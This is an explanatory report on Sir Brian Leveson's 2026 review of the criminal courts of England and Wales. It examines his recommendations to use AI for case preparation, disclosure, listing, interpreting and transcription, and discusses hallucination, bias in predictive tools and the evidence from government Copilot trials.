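# The Leveson review's recommendation to use AI in the criminal courts of England and Wales

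## What is the backlog, and what was Sir Brian Leveson asked to do?

On 4 February 2026 Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, published the second and last part of the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts. The criminal courts of England and Wales now take years to try some cases, and the government had asked him how they could work faster without becoming less fair. He recommended, among other things, that police, prosecutors and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare cases, sift evidence, schedule trials, transcribe hearings and interpret. It should serve "solely to augment rather than replace human decision-making", as quoted in Julia Szaniszlo's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge*.

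Leveson is best known outside the law for his 2012 inquiry into the press after the phone-hacking scandal, but he spent most of his career in criminal law, first as a barrister from 1970 and then as a judge. He retired in 2019 as President of the Queen's Bench Division, one of the top posts in the judiciary. His review covers only England and Wales, according to the Ministry of Justice's page on the *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026). Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own courts.

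### From arrest to sentence

Leveson set out how a case moves through the system in Part I of the *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*, which the Ministry of Justice published in July 2025. Suppose the police arrest a man for burglary. They collect CCTV footage, fingerprints, witness statements and the messages on his phone. If they need more time, they can release him on bail. A custody officer can allow three months, senior officers can extend that to nine, and anything much longer needs a court's approval. The police can instead release him "under investigation", which has no legal time limit. In a 2019 survey of 109 lawyers by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, 69 had cases where the suspect had been released under investigation for between 18 months and two years. The backlog figures don't include this waiting, because they count a case only once it reaches the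 Crown Court.

The next step is deciding whether to charge the suspect. The police can charge many lesser offences themselves, but in most serious cases the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which also conducts the prosecution, decides. A CPS prosecutor considers whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction and, if it does, whether prosecuting is in the public interest. In the last three months of 2024, the CPS charged the suspect in 80% of the cases that reached it.

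The man then appears in a magistrates' court. These courts handle more than 90% of criminal cases, without a jury, before either a professional district judge or lay magistrates with a legal adviser. Minor offences stay there, while the most serious, such as murder and rape, go to the Crown Court. Burglary is usually an "either way" offence, which either court can try. Magistrates may send such a case to the Crown Court if they decide it is too serious for them. When Leveson began work, the defendant could also insist on a jury, a right that ministers said in December 2025 they would abolish.

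In the Crown Court, a judge holds a plea and trial preparation hearing, where the defendant pleads guilty or not guilty. A guilty plea reduces the sentence by a third if entered at the first opportunity, but by only a tenth if entered on the first day of trial. In 2024, 61% of Crown Court defendants pleaded guilty. If the defendant pleads not guilty, the case needs a trial date, a courtroom and a judge. Judges arrange these with staff of His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts, in a process called listing. Meanwhile, the prosecution must review its unused material, meaning relevant items that the investigation found but the prosecution will not rely on, and give the defence anything that might undermine the prosecution's case or help the defence. This duty is called disclosure. The case then goes to trial before a jury, as only about 1% of criminal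 cases did in 2024. If the jury convicts, the judge passes sentence, and may first ask for a report from the Probation Service.

Nobody is in charge of this whole sequence. The Home Office funds the police, the CPS answers to the Attorney General, and HMCTS answers jointly to the Lord Chancellor (the minister responsible for justice), the Lady Chief Justice and its own board. Defence lawyers are independent of all of them. Leveson noted that none of these bodies has to use its own resources to help another, and their computer systems connect poorly.

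### How far behind the courts are

The backlog, known in official statistics as the open caseload, is the cases that the Crown Court has received but not yet completed. In the overview to the *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*, Leveson put it at nearly 80,000 in September 2025, more than double the 2019 level, and said the worst-hit courts were setting trial dates in 2030.

The backlog has more than doubled since 2019, which was a low point. The open caseload rose from about 32,000 in 1990 to 55,000 in 2014, then fell to 33,000 by 2018. The September 2025 figure is roughly 45% above the 2014 peak, though the comparison is inexact because the counting method changed in 2016. The caseload grew by about 7,000 cases a year from 2019 to 2024, a rate unprecedented in these figures, compared with about 1,000 a year between 1990 and 2014.

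Cases take longer as a result. According to Part I, the average time from arrival at the Crown Court to completion rose from 141 days in 2019 to 239 in 2024, and from 202 to 333 for sexual offences. Some cases take much longer. Leveson cited a BBC report about a boy of 17 accused of a serious violent crime in January 2018. The court moved his trial six times, the last time to January 2025, when he was 24 and had suffered a breakdown. The number of people in prison awaiting trial almost doubled between 2018 and 2024, to about 17,000. Some victims withdraw, although Leveson conceded that the evidence on when and why they do so is limited.

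### What went wrong

Leveson put chronic underfunding first among the causes of the backlog. He cited a finding by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research body, that the Ministry of Justice's day-to-day spending in 2025/26 would be 14% below its 2007/08 level in real terms. The most direct effect on the courts was on sitting days, the unit in which the government pays for court capacity. A sitting day is one judge hearing cases in one courtroom for a day. The Crown Court's allocation fell from about 109,000 days in 2015/16 to 82,000 in 2019/20, on the reasoning that fewer cases were coming in. When the number of new cases began to rise, the allocation was slow to follow. Leveson suggested that, with hindsight, the courts might have used their spare capacity in the 2010s to clear old cases. Court buildings also decayed, and a failed fire alarm at Birmingham's magistrates' court led to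 the loss of 4,176 courtroom days in under two years.

The number of duty solicitors, who advise people at police stations and magistrates' courts, dropped by about a quarter between 2017 and 2024. The number of publicly funded criminal barristers also fell, but by 2023/24 it had returned almost exactly to its 2017/18 level. However, the share of these barristers with between eight and 22 years in practice went from 44% to 31%. The loss of mid-career barristers matters because a trial needs a barrister who can handle it.

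The volume of evidence has grown enormously. Leveson calculated that the contents of an ordinary 256-gigabyte phone, if printed, would make a stack slightly taller than Mont Blanc. The average case at the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes the largest frauds, grew from about two million documents in 2010 to six million in 2017. AI is a more obvious response to this cause of the backlog than to the others. Leveson has since said that prosecutors faced "disaster" if they could not use AI to get through the digital material, according to Law360's *Leveson Warns Justice System Faces Disaster Without AI* (2026).

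Trials also got longer. A jury trial for one of the most serious offences took about 11 hours of court time in 2001 and over 22 in 2024. Leveson attributed much of this increase to reforms he supports, including rules on police conduct, help for vulnerable witnesses and fuller written directions to jurors. He did not want them reversed, so a large part of the workload would remain. The changing mix of cases has also added to the workload. Sexual offence cases arriving for trial rose from about 5,000 a year in 2018 to 10,400 in 2024.

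During the first COVID-19 lockdown in 2020, the number of cases the Crown Court completed fell by 47%, and by the end of 2021 the open caseload had grown by around 20,500. It had just begun to shrink when criminal barristers took four months of industrial action over fees in 2022, and it rose by another 4,100 that year. Even if the pandemic and the industrial action caused all of this growth, they explain under 60% of the increase between early 2019 and the end of 2024. The rest is most likely because 19% more cases were arriving each year by 2024 than in 2019, and the courts could not keep up.

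Courts under this strain also waste more of their time. The share of trials that were "ineffective", meaning they did not go ahead on the listed day and needed a new date, rose from 11% in 2016 to 16% in 2024, often because one side was not ready. The share that did go ahead fell from 36% to 27%. Delay also leads to more delay by encouraging defendants to plead guilty late, after everyone else has prepared for trial. A guilty defendant whose trial is years away has a reason to wait and hope that the witnesses give up. The share of defendants who pleaded guilty to all charges only at their fourth hearing or later rose from 12% in 2019 to 22% in 2024.

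### The commission

Shabana Mahmood, then Lord Chancellor, announced the review on 12 December 2024. The terms of reference, on the Ministry of Justice's guidance page *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*, set two tasks: to find longer-term reforms that would keep more cases in the lower courts, and to examine the efficiency of the process from charge to verdict. AI comes under the last of four items in the second task, in which the ministry asked Leveson to consider how new technologies might improve the courts. PublicTechnology's *Review of courts system asked to consider AI* (2024) described technology as one of the review's two key strands, which rather overstates its role.

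The terms also let Leveson look at the police and the CPS wherever their work affects the courts, which is why the review has so much about how detectives and prosecutors handle their files.

He divided the review in the same way. Part I, on structure, was published on 9 July 2025. Part II, on efficiency, was due that autumn but came out the following February. In the foreword to Part I, he thanked three advisers: David Ormerod, a professor of criminal law, and Chris Mayer and Shaun McNally, both former senior court administrators. By October 2025, the ministry's page listed five. The two new advisers were Jay Bangle, a former chief technology officer at HMCTS now at a consultancy that has worked for several government departments, and Katie Atkinson, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool who has studied AI and law for over 20 years. The review therefore had technical expertise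 to draw on, including experience of the courts' own systems.

Leveson delivered an earlier report, the *Review of Efficiency in Criminal Proceedings*, to the judiciary in January 2015, under instructions not to propose new legislation. Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, counted 56 recommendations, including more video links to prisons and police stations and more body-worn cameras. According to the ministry's terms of reference, most were in place by 2016. But ten years after the report, Leveson found it "particularly disappointing" that key recommendations on moving cases along had made no progress. Part II covers much of the same ground, so this record is a fair reason for caution about how quickly its proposals will take effect.

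### Money, reform and efficiency together

Leveson's central argument is that the courts need more money, a different structure and greater efficiency, all at once. AI falls almost entirely under efficiency.

Extra money alone could not have provided enough Crown Court sitting days in time. The government funded a record 110,000 days for 2025/26, but keeping pace with the ministry's central forecast of demand would have taken about 126,000. Part I estimates that the existing judges could sit for at most 113,000 days. Courtrooms, prosecutors and defence lawyers were also in short supply.

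Leveson's main proposal in Part I was to use juries less by creating a "Bench Division" of the Crown Court, where a judge and two magistrates would try cases likely to bring a sentence of three years or less. Such a court works faster and can sit in rooms with no space for a jury, which is partly why he could recommend increasing sitting days to 130,000 in the longer run.

Leveson's view that efficiency alone would also fall short rests more on judgement. "The system is too broken", he wrote in Part I, and in the overview he added that efficiency measures on their own could not even keep up with the cases now coming in, let alone reduce the backlog. He had helped to manage these courts for nearly two decades, and his view is a reason to keep expectations of software low. He still wanted efficiency, partly because it would help to show the Treasury that the courts were not wasting public money.

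Leveson warned ministers in Part I against treating his proposals as a "pick-n-mix", but later told MPs that he had not meant they must accept every one. *Reviewing the Leveson Review Part II*, a critical commentary in London Metropolitan University's repository, calls this somewhat paradoxical. The two statements seem largely compatible, because his point was that one or two measures would not be enough, and a government can accept that while rejecting some of his proposals. The commentary's criticism that the review contains unreferenced argument is stronger, since Leveson described Part I as a policy review and said he had kept the footnotes down. He has also said that he cannot guarantee success.

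Leveson made 180 recommendations, 45 in Part I of his review and 135 in Part II. The total is sometimes given as 135, the number in a government statement to UK Parliament (2026), which covers only Part II. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) answers recommendations from both parts by number. Both totals include recommendations that are not about AI, since Part II also deals with mental health services, crumbling buildings and whether prison vans should use bus lanes.

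### Language models and hallucination

"AI" is a loose term. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts Part 2 Easy Read* defines it as computer science that makes machines able to help people learn, solve problems and make decisions, which would cover programs that schedule trials as well as programs that write. Many of the proposals depend on large language models. These learn which words tend to go together from vast amounts of text, and can then summarise, draft, translate and answer questions. Calder et al. (2026) identified 15 tasks that language models could do for the police in England and Wales, such as summarising intelligence and transcribing statements, along with 17 risks.

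The best-known risk is hallucination, when a model presents something false as fact. LSE DSI's *Week 10*, a set of teaching slides from the London School of Economics, explains that the model produces text that has the right form and suits the context, so a made-up court judgment comes with a normal-looking citation. UK courts have already ruled on a number of hallucination cases, according to the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas*. A lawyer can look up a judgment in a database, but to catch an invented line in the summary of a witness's account, someone has to go back to the recording or the witness.

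## Which uses of AI does the review recommend, and which does it reject?

Leveson discusses hallucination and bias in Part II but still recommends AI at almost every stage of a criminal case. *Reviewing the Leveson Review Part II* quotes him endorsing "widespread adoption" of AI tools because of their "significant efficiency gains". Elsewhere he suggests that the courts may be working in an "unrecognisable" environment within a decade. He objects to only a few uses. He warns against predictive tools, would keep AI interpreting out of trials and sentencing hearings, and does not want any system to make a decision that belongs to a person.

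Leveson's overview goes through the uses of AI stage by stage, without grouping them or discussing prediction. The groups, the warning and the exact wording on human decisions come from the review's two long volumes, which Szaniszlo summarised for the legal news site Legal Cheek.

### Productivity, insight and accessibility tools

Leveson divides the acceptable uses of AI into productivity tools, insight tools and accessibility tools, Szaniszlo reports.

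Productivity tools do routine office work, such as drafting a document or summarising a case file. Leveson's example is Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into the company's office software, which he wants "to support staff in managing their day-to-day responsibilities". Naming a product seems to be an exception for him, because according to LexisNexis' *AI, Remote Hearings and Case Management* (2026), he avoided naming platforms and instead described types of technology and what they should be able to do. Some staff may need more basic training before they can use Copilot. The Independent Review of the Criminal Courts' *The problems in criminal courts in England and Wales*, the Easy Read version of Part II, also proposes training the CPS and every police force to use Microsoft 365 and Teams.

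Insight tools analyse material and draw someone's attention to something in it. Recommendation 80 looks like the clearest example, although Szaniszlo does not label it as one. It would give CPS prosecutors AI that analyses the evidence and might spot gaps in the file, such as a missing document. Suppose an officer's notes in the burglary case mention two cameras, but the file has footage from only one. An insight tool could alert the prosecutor to the missing footage, while a productivity tool could shorten the notes.

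Accessibility tools help people follow a case or take part in it, for example by translating for a defendant who speaks no English. The Easy Read version also suggests putting AI on the government's website to help the public learn how criminal justice works. Transcription could count as an accessibility tool, because a transcript lets someone who missed a hearing find out what happened, but the benefits Szaniszlo mentions are speed and lower cost, which seem closer to productivity.

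These categories describe purposes, and one language model could serve all three by drafting a letter, comparing two witness statements and translating a charge. The category is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a mistake could do. Summarising a case file counts as productivity, the most routine of the three, but a prosecutor who reads only the summary will decide whether to charge someone based on what the model kept.

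### What the rule on human decisions covers

Leveson's rule is that AI should "augment rather than replace" human decision-making. The police, prosecutors and courts have since agreed on almost the same principle, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales.

The rule reserves decision-making for people, so a prosecutor must still decide whether to charge, and a judge must still decide on the sentence. But much of the work in a criminal case is reading, sorting, summarising and translating, and AI may do all of that as long as a person makes the final decision.

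A court could replace an interpreter with software and still comply with the rule, because interpreters make no legal decisions. Leveson recommends something close to this in his overview. He wants to pilot simultaneous AI interpreting and then use it "in any case where interpreters are not available", as well as in preliminary hearings. When no interpreter is available, the software would be doing the interpreter's job rather than augmenting it. The judge remains responsible for the fairness of the hearing, but probably doesn't speak the language and can't tell whether the translation is right.

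A separate restriction protects defendants: AI would not interpret at trials or sentencing hearings. But its wording is unclear. In the overview, the words "but not trial or sentencing" end a sentence that covers both preliminary hearings and cases with no interpreter available. They probably apply to both. On a narrower reading, however, a court could use AI at a trial if no interpreter could be found, which is when the temptation to use it would be strongest.

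### Safeguards

Leveson's safeguards vary by tool. The strictest wording is in recommendation 84, on disclosure, which the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) reproduces in full. Leveson recommends that the police and prosecutors use AI to summarise the items on their schedules of unused material, but only "following successful pilots and a positive evaluation". The recommendation doesn't specify a standard of accuracy for the summaries, but it gives the agencies a reason to stop if the pilots go badly.

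Leveson writes in the overview that, after the pilot, AI interpreting "ought then to be deployed", subject to contractual arrangements. He does not say that the pilot must succeed first, although he explicitly sets that condition for disclosure. He may have assumed that nobody would roll out a system that had failed its pilot, but he could easily have stated the condition here too.

Other safeguards apply more generally. In the overview, Leveson asks for a specialist team to evaluate the main reforms from the outset against a clear baseline. The defence would be able to propose terms for the prosecution to use when searching the unused material. The Easy Read version of the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts adds a senior post to oversee safe technology and AI across the system, and refers to existing rules on the use of AI written by people in the courts. Katie Atkinson, the computer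 scientist on Leveson's panel, advised on deploying AI responsibly, according to the University of Liverpool's *Sir Brian Leveson reflects on the Criminal Courts Review*.

In *Reviewing the Leveson Review Part II*, Shaun Yates calls Leveson's caution "somewhat performative" given the scale of the review's recommendations. That seems unfair to recommendation 84, because making a rollout depend on a positive evaluation is a real constraint. Yates has a better case on interpreting. Leveson acknowledged that current AI translation performs poorly but predicted that it "may surpass human interpreting in the near future", and the recommendation depends heavily on that prediction.

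Before Part II came out, academics at PROBabLE Futures, a research project at Northumbria University, had asked for more caution. *Consultation Response to Sir Brian Levesons Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025) warned that inaccurate output from AI tools could have serious knock-on effects in the criminal justice system. It called for urgent work on reliability, validity, uncertainty and transparency before AI-generated evidence became ubiquitous. It suggested mock trials as one way of doing this, and said the courts might need new rules of evidence. The nearest proposals in the Easy Read version are training judges on scientific evidence, employing experts in digital evidence and recording how often deepfakes appear in court. These would help with forged videos but do much less about bad summaries written by the system's own software.

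### The recommendations in the order of a case

Leveson's overview and the Easy Read version don't number the recommendations, so the numbers come from the official responses and the commentaries. A dash means that none of them gives a number. The last column lists the people who are responsible now, because Leveson's rule would keep them responsible.

| Stage | Recommendation | What the tool would do | Who remains responsible |
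|---|---|---|---|
| Police investigation | – | Summarise evidence, help draft witness statements and hand work over to colleagues | The investigating officer |
| Charging | 80 | Analyse evidence and flag gaps in the file | The CPS prosecutor |
| Disclosure | 84 | Summarise the items on schedules of unused material | The police disclosure officer and the prosecutor |
| Before the first hearing | – | Summarise the initial prosecution papers | HMCTS staff and others who review the case |
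| Listing | 92, 94 and 95 | Help to schedule Crown Court cases | The judge, with listing officers |
| Interpreting | In the 130s | Interpret at preliminary hearings and where no interpreter is available | The judge or magistrates |
| Pre-sentence report | – | Help to prepare the report | The probation officer for the report, the judge or magistrates for the sentence |
| Transcription | Part I, for appeals | Transcribe hearings, including the parts of a magistrates' court recording that an appeal needs | The court; on an appeal, the Crown Court judge |
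| Staff training | – | Improve operational skills | Each agency |

Some of these recommendations have less to do with AI than the table suggests. Recommendation 92, which the Judiciary of England and Wales quotes, is for senior judges to write a national framework for listing, with consistent terms and a weighting for each factor that affects a case's priority. Judges could do that on paper, although the framework must be "readily capable of being turned into a digital listing tool". UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026), a statement by David Lammy as Lord Chancellor, shows that recommendations 94 and 95 do involve AI.

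Leveson's overview refers only to "technology" for pre-sentence reports. The Easy Read version mentions an online form and a shorter type of report, neither of which needs AI. It also leaves open whether the people who check police case files should use "AI or human expertise". That is sensible, because what matters is whether the file is complete when it reaches the prosecutor.

Leveson recommends that agencies use AI to improve their staff's skills. This is different from teaching staff how to use AI and when to distrust it, and they will need both. An article for SCL, the Society for Computers and Law, points to the government's well-known difficulty in recruiting and, above all, keeping people with digital skills.

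The order of the table also helps explain PROBabLE Futures' worry about knock-on effects. Suppose an AI summary of a witness interview leaves out the witness's doubt about a face. If the officer misses the omission, the prosecutor may receive a file that looks stronger than it is. A second tool could then check that file for gaps without access to the original interview, and a third could condense it for court staff. Each person in the last column would still be responsible for a decision, but might base it on an error made several steps earlier.

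### Why forecasting a trial is different from forecasting a person

According to Szaniszlo, Leveson uses the term "predictive tools" for systems that analyse data to forecast outcomes. Leveson thinks these systems have too much potential for bias.

A system that predicts whether someone will reoffend can be unfair because it learns from records of who the police caught, not of everyone who committed crimes. If officers patrol one neighbourhood much more heavily than another, its residents will have more arrests and convictions even if people in both places behave the same way. The system will then rate residents of the heavily patrolled neighbourhood as more dangerous. A judge who relies on that rating may give them longer sentences, and the unfairness is harder to see because the score looks precise.

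But Leveson also backs AI in listing, which requires forecasts of how long each trial will take. In a February 2026 statement recorded by UK Parliament, Lammy addressed the listing recommendations and said that pilots had begun at Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts to give listing officers better information about "how long cases are likely to take". A tool that does this by analysing data is forecasting a future outcome, so it meets Leveson's definition of a predictive tool.

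Leveson presumably wanted to allow the listing tool but exclude reoffending scores, and his rule on human decisions doesn't achieve that. Szaniszlo reports that he thinks predictive tools carry too much potential for bias and that nobody should use them in a way that replaces human judgement. If he meant to exclude all prediction, he excluded the listing tool as well. If he meant only that a person must have the final say, a judge could look at a reoffending score before passing sentence, and the warning would add nothing to the rule that already covers every other tool.

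One good reason to treat the two differently is the harm a wrong forecast can do. If a trial runs two days longer than forecast, the next case has to wait or move to another courtroom. That disruption matters in a system with this backlog, but nobody goes to prison because of it. A wrong forecast of reoffending can keep someone in prison who would have committed no further crime.

Courts can also check estimates of trial length much more easily than predictions of reoffending. A court knows how long a trial took as soon as it ends, and after a few hundred trials it can see whether the tool estimates better than its listing officers. Reoffending takes years to measure, and the records again depend on whom the police catch. If a court imprisons someone because of a high score, it cannot learn what they would have done if free. Better data would also not remove the objection of principle that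 a court using a reoffending score judges a person partly by what other people with similar records have done. That objection does not apply to estimates of trial length, which involve no judgement of anyone's character.

Listing could still be biased. Suppose trials with interpreters have tended to run long. A tool that had learned this would allow more days for them, and a court looking to fill a short gap in its diary would keep choosing other cases. People who needed interpreters would then wait longer, even though no one intended it. The court could detect this if someone thought to compare waiting times.

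Neither Leveson's overview nor Szaniszlo's account distinguishes forecasts about trials from forecasts about people. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a study of British criminal justice, separates data analysis, which excludes machine learning and predictions of any kind, from risk prediction, which uses past data to predict future risk, such as where and when crimes will occur. An AI estimate of trial length fits neither category very well. It is a prediction, so it is not data analysis, and calling it risk prediction would group it with tools that forecast crime.

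The lack of a clear line will matter more if the tools are used for more ambitious tasks. Leveson explains in the overview that courts often list more trials than they can hear, because they expect some defendants to plead guilty late and some prosecutions to collapse. Software that helped courts do this well would need to estimate which trials were unlikely to go ahead, which means forecasting whether a particular defendant will plead guilty. It would be troubling if a court gave someone a less secure trial date because people in similar cases usually plead guilty. Lammy described the pilots only in terms of how long cases take, so this is a possible next step and not a description of the current tool.

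Charging raises a similar difficulty because the prosecutor's test of a realistic prospect of conviction is a forecast of what a court will do. Recommendation 80 largely avoids the problem if the tool only looks for missing documents and helps the prosecutor find relevant evidence. If the tool also rated the strength of the evidence by comparing the case with past verdicts, it would be predicting the outcome of the trial, and any bias in those verdicts could affect who is charged.

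The most sensitive case is the pre-sentence report, which probation officers use partly to assess how likely an offender is to commit further crimes. Software that transfers an offender's details into an online form is a productivity tool, but using it to draft the risk assessment comes close to the kind of prediction Leveson warned against, even if a probation officer signs the report and a judge decides the sentence. His overview recommends using technology to prepare these reports but does not specify which parts it should not be used for.

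## How would AI help police and prosecutors prepare a case?

Before the CPS can decide whether to charge the burglary suspect, a police officer has to build a case file containing the witness statements, the exhibits, a summary of the evidence and schedules of the unused material. A supervisor should check the file, and in many forces so does a second checker, often called a gatekeeper. The police then send it electronically to the CPS, where administrative staff check that the right documents have arrived before a prosecutor reads it. If the suspect is not in custody, the prosecutor has 28 days to authorise a charge, end the case or send the police an "action plan" asking for more material. An action plan stops the 28-day period, and a new one begins when the police have dealt with the plan.

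Charging decisions took 29 days on average in 2019 and 46 days by September 2024, according to *Joint case building by the police and Crown Prosecution Service* (2025). For this report, the CPS and police inspectorates (HMCPSI and HMICFRS) visited 12 forces and examined 120 cases.

### Where files get stuck

Only 41% of the files met the national standard when the police first submitted them. Police supervisors should have rejected 60% but rejected only 39%, and many admitted they had little time to check files properly. They tended to check that documents were there rather than assess their quality. Gatekeepers added another check, but files waited an average of ten weeks for it in one force. CPS staff then wrongly accepted 32% of the files, so prosecutors had to ask for the missing material later.

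The CPS most often sent a file back because it had not correctly received something the police had sent. Often an officer had given a document the wrong name, so it went to the wrong part of the CPS's system. Some CPS staff told the inspectors that they would reject the file rather than search for the missing document. Other common reasons for sending a file back were missing exhibits, missing statements and incomplete schedules of unused material.

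The electronic link between the two organisations causes many of these failures. It was meant to spare staff from typing the same information into both systems, but in many forces it cannot carry a document larger than one megabyte, so officers have to split or compress medical records and phone downloads. Some witness statements arrive blank. In 14% of cases, prosecutors typed their action plan into a part of the form that the link does not transfer properly, and the officer never learned what they wanted.

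AI will not stop documents from getting lost between systems. Reviewers have asked for connected systems since 1998, and Leveson asks again, partly to reduce retyping. The police and CPS are also developing a Digital Case File, ordinary software that will prevent an officer from submitting a file until certain fields are complete. It might prevent more rejections than a language model would. Progress on the wider plan has been slow. The inspectors wanted a national criminal justice strategy by July 2026, but CJJI (2026), the joint body for the justice inspectorates, recorded in an April 2026 progress log that the Ministry of Justice would return to the idea after Part II of Leveson's review.

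### Finding the gaps in a file

Many cases have gaps of the kind that the AI in recommendation 80 is meant to find. The prosecution and police inspectorates, HMCPSI and HMICFRS, judged that prosecutors had missed at least one necessary action in 71% of cases, and three or more in 41%. A checklist could confirm that a burglary file contains CCTV footage, but not that footage from a second camera is missing.

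This check would be more useful before the file leaves the police station. If only the prosecutor has the tool, every gap it finds means another action plan and another 28 days. The Easy Read version of the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts suggests working towards having AI or human experts check case papers, which could happen while the police still have the file.

A tool that looks for gaps may also flag too many. In a quarter of cases, prosecutors were already asking for unnecessary or irrelevant material before charge. Interviews in the UK government's *Progression of cases submitted by the police to the CPS* help explain why. Sometimes the police forget an item that everyone agrees is essential, but sometimes the investigator and the prosecutor disagree about what the case needs. Software can help with forgotten items, but investigators and prosecutors usually need to talk to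 resolve a disagreement, and 77% of the action plans prosecutors sent before charge gave no contact details.

Leveson's proposed police tool for summarising evidence and handing over work would also be valuable, because the officer in charge had changed in 28% of the inspected cases.

After charge, AI would summarise the initial details of the prosecution case (the papers for the first hearing) for court staff. The Independent adds that Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) lawyers would use AI to draft summaries of case files, and court officials would use it to review witness statements. AI would mainly save reading time, since the first-hearing papers are usually on time already. The CPS met its deadline for them in 96% of cases in 2025-26, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026).

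### Abolishing redaction or automating it

Redaction means removing personal information, such as a home address or date of birth, from a document. Since the end of 2020, guidelines have required the police to redact most material before the CPS sees it. A review commissioned by the Home Office estimated that investigators spend 770,000 hours a year redacting unused text material. It also estimated that police spend 210,000 hours a year redacting about 38,000 files that never lead to a charge, or around five and a half hours per file. The CPS told the inspectors that these estimates seemed to mix time spent redacting with time spent reading. Officers would still have to read the material to decide what was relevant, even if they no longer had to redact it.

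Leveson would abolish redaction before charge. He says some redaction processes go beyond what the law requires, and the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, had already reached a similar view. The risk to the people named is very low while only the police and the CPS have the material. The inspectors agreed that redaction should wait until the prosecution is ready to give material to the defence or the court.

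Others want software to do the redaction. Forces have been able to buy four automated redaction tools through a national contract since 2024, and Computer Weekly quotes a call for "ethical, secure and accurate advanced technology" to streamline redaction, among other tasks. For a case that ends without a charge, abolishing redaction is clearly better, because it takes no time and cannot introduce an error. Automation would still be useful after charge, but mistakes are more dangerous then. Missing a witness's address in a document for the prosecutor is unlikely to do much harm, but missing it in a document for the defendant could put the witness in danger.

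Leveson's simplest remedy, ending redaction before charge, depends on the same poor computer systems that already delay the files, however. The police and CPS tried sending unredacted files but gave up because those systems made extra work and increased the risk of a data breach. Somebody would also have to redact the material after charge, and the inspectors warned that the CPS does not have the staff.

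### What the trials measured

The Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS will use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promises to use AI "ethically to enhance efficiency in the delivery of justice". The service's largest visible commitment is to Microsoft Copilot. In May 2025, its procurement notice *Microsoft Co-Pilot* (2025) set out a planned three-year contract worth £6.8 million before tax. If the contract covered all of the roughly 8,000 staff, it would cost about £280 per person per year, so Copilot would need to save little time to pay for itself. But the notice gave no trial results, and the best evidence comes from other departments.

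The largest trial was the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which ran for three months in late 2024. The UK government announced an average saving of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Work and Pensions found a smaller saving among its central office staff (Markson, *Copilot trial*, 2026), while the Ministry of Justice published a slightly larger one, along with enthusiastic comments from users.

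The most careful study was the Department for Business and Trade's *Microsoft 365 Copilot evaluation*. Staff kept diaries of their work, and the evaluators also observed people doing particular tasks, because diary entries can be exaggerated. Copilot saved a little time on most tasks, especially writing, but made some slower. The evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025).

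The CPS has also tested its own tool for writing routine letters and emails using details from its case management system. Government Transformation's *CPS trials AI tool to transform routine correspondence* describes the tool as combining OpenAI's GPT-4 language model with fixed templates.

| Tool | Users | Time saved | How measured | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot across government | 20,000 | 26 minutes a day | Staff estimates | No error rate with the published saving |
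| Copilot at Work and Pensions | 3,549 | 19 minutes a day | Staff reports | No error rate with the published saving; 73% of staff reported better work |
| Copilot and ChatGPT at the Ministry of Justice | Over 2,000 | About 30 minutes a day | No method given with the figure | No error rate with the published saving |
| Copilot at Business and Trade | 1,000 | Small savings on most tasks, losses on some | Diaries and observed tasks | Evaluators examined accuracy in the observed tasks |
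| CPS letter-drafting tool | About 30 | No figure reported | Pilot | Staff review every draft |
| Police redaction tools | Some forces | "Significant", with no figure | Inspectors' visits | Inspectors called for rigorous accuracy checks |

Police summarising tools are missing from the table because the inspectors gave no results for them. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, Sargeant (2026) reviewed AI in the civil, family and administrative courts for the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds research. She found that evaluations there relied on users' own reports of time saved, and thought evaluations in criminal justice had the same weakness. The trials in the table make it plausible that Copilot would save a prosecutor some time on emails and routine drafting. They are weak evidence that it would improve a charging decision, since most of the staff involved were doing ordinary office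 work.

Two much larger figures should be treated with caution. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) announced that new digital tools had saved 3.4 million hours in 2025-26. That is over 400 hours for each member of staff, or about a quarter of a full-time working year. For the previous year, the CPS's *Our year in numbers* gave a headline saving of just over 20,000 hours, from automating emails. The newer claim does not mention AI, and a saving that large ought to be visible in the CPS's performance. The share of charging decisions made within 28 days rose from 67% to 71%, but still missed the 75% target.

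Ministers expect PoliceAI, a government programme, to save the police six million hours a year, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. That is almost eight times the estimate for redacting unused text, so most of the saving would have to come from other work.

### A witness statement that is too tidy

Leveson also recommends using AI to draft witness statements. This carries a different risk from using it for emails, because the statement is itself evidence. Suppose a neighbour who saw a burglar leave tells the officer, "He had a dark jacket on. Navy, I think, or it could have been black." The AI draft reads, "He was wearing a navy jacket with a hood." The tool has removed her doubt about the colour and added a hood she never mentioned, perhaps because it had access to the rest of the file, where a description of the CCTV includes one. If police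 have found a navy hooded jacket at the suspect's home, the draft matches it more closely than her own account did.

The officer has the best chance of noticing, if he reads the draft straight after the conversation. But he may be handling 25 or 30 other investigations, and the draft looks like a good statement. The neighbour has the next chance, when she reads it and signs a declaration that it is true. She might object to the hood, but she might also assume that the police know what they are doing, or no longer be sure whether she mentioned it.

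After she signs, the error is much harder to spot. The supervisor and the CPS's administrative staff will find a signed statement where they expect one. The prosecutor will see that the neighbour's statement matches the CCTV on the hood, and will reasonably treat them as two independent sources when there is only one. A tool built for recommendation 80 could make the same mistake, because it would find a match and no gap. It could catch the error only if someone gave it a recording of what she originally said, such as the officer's body-worn video.

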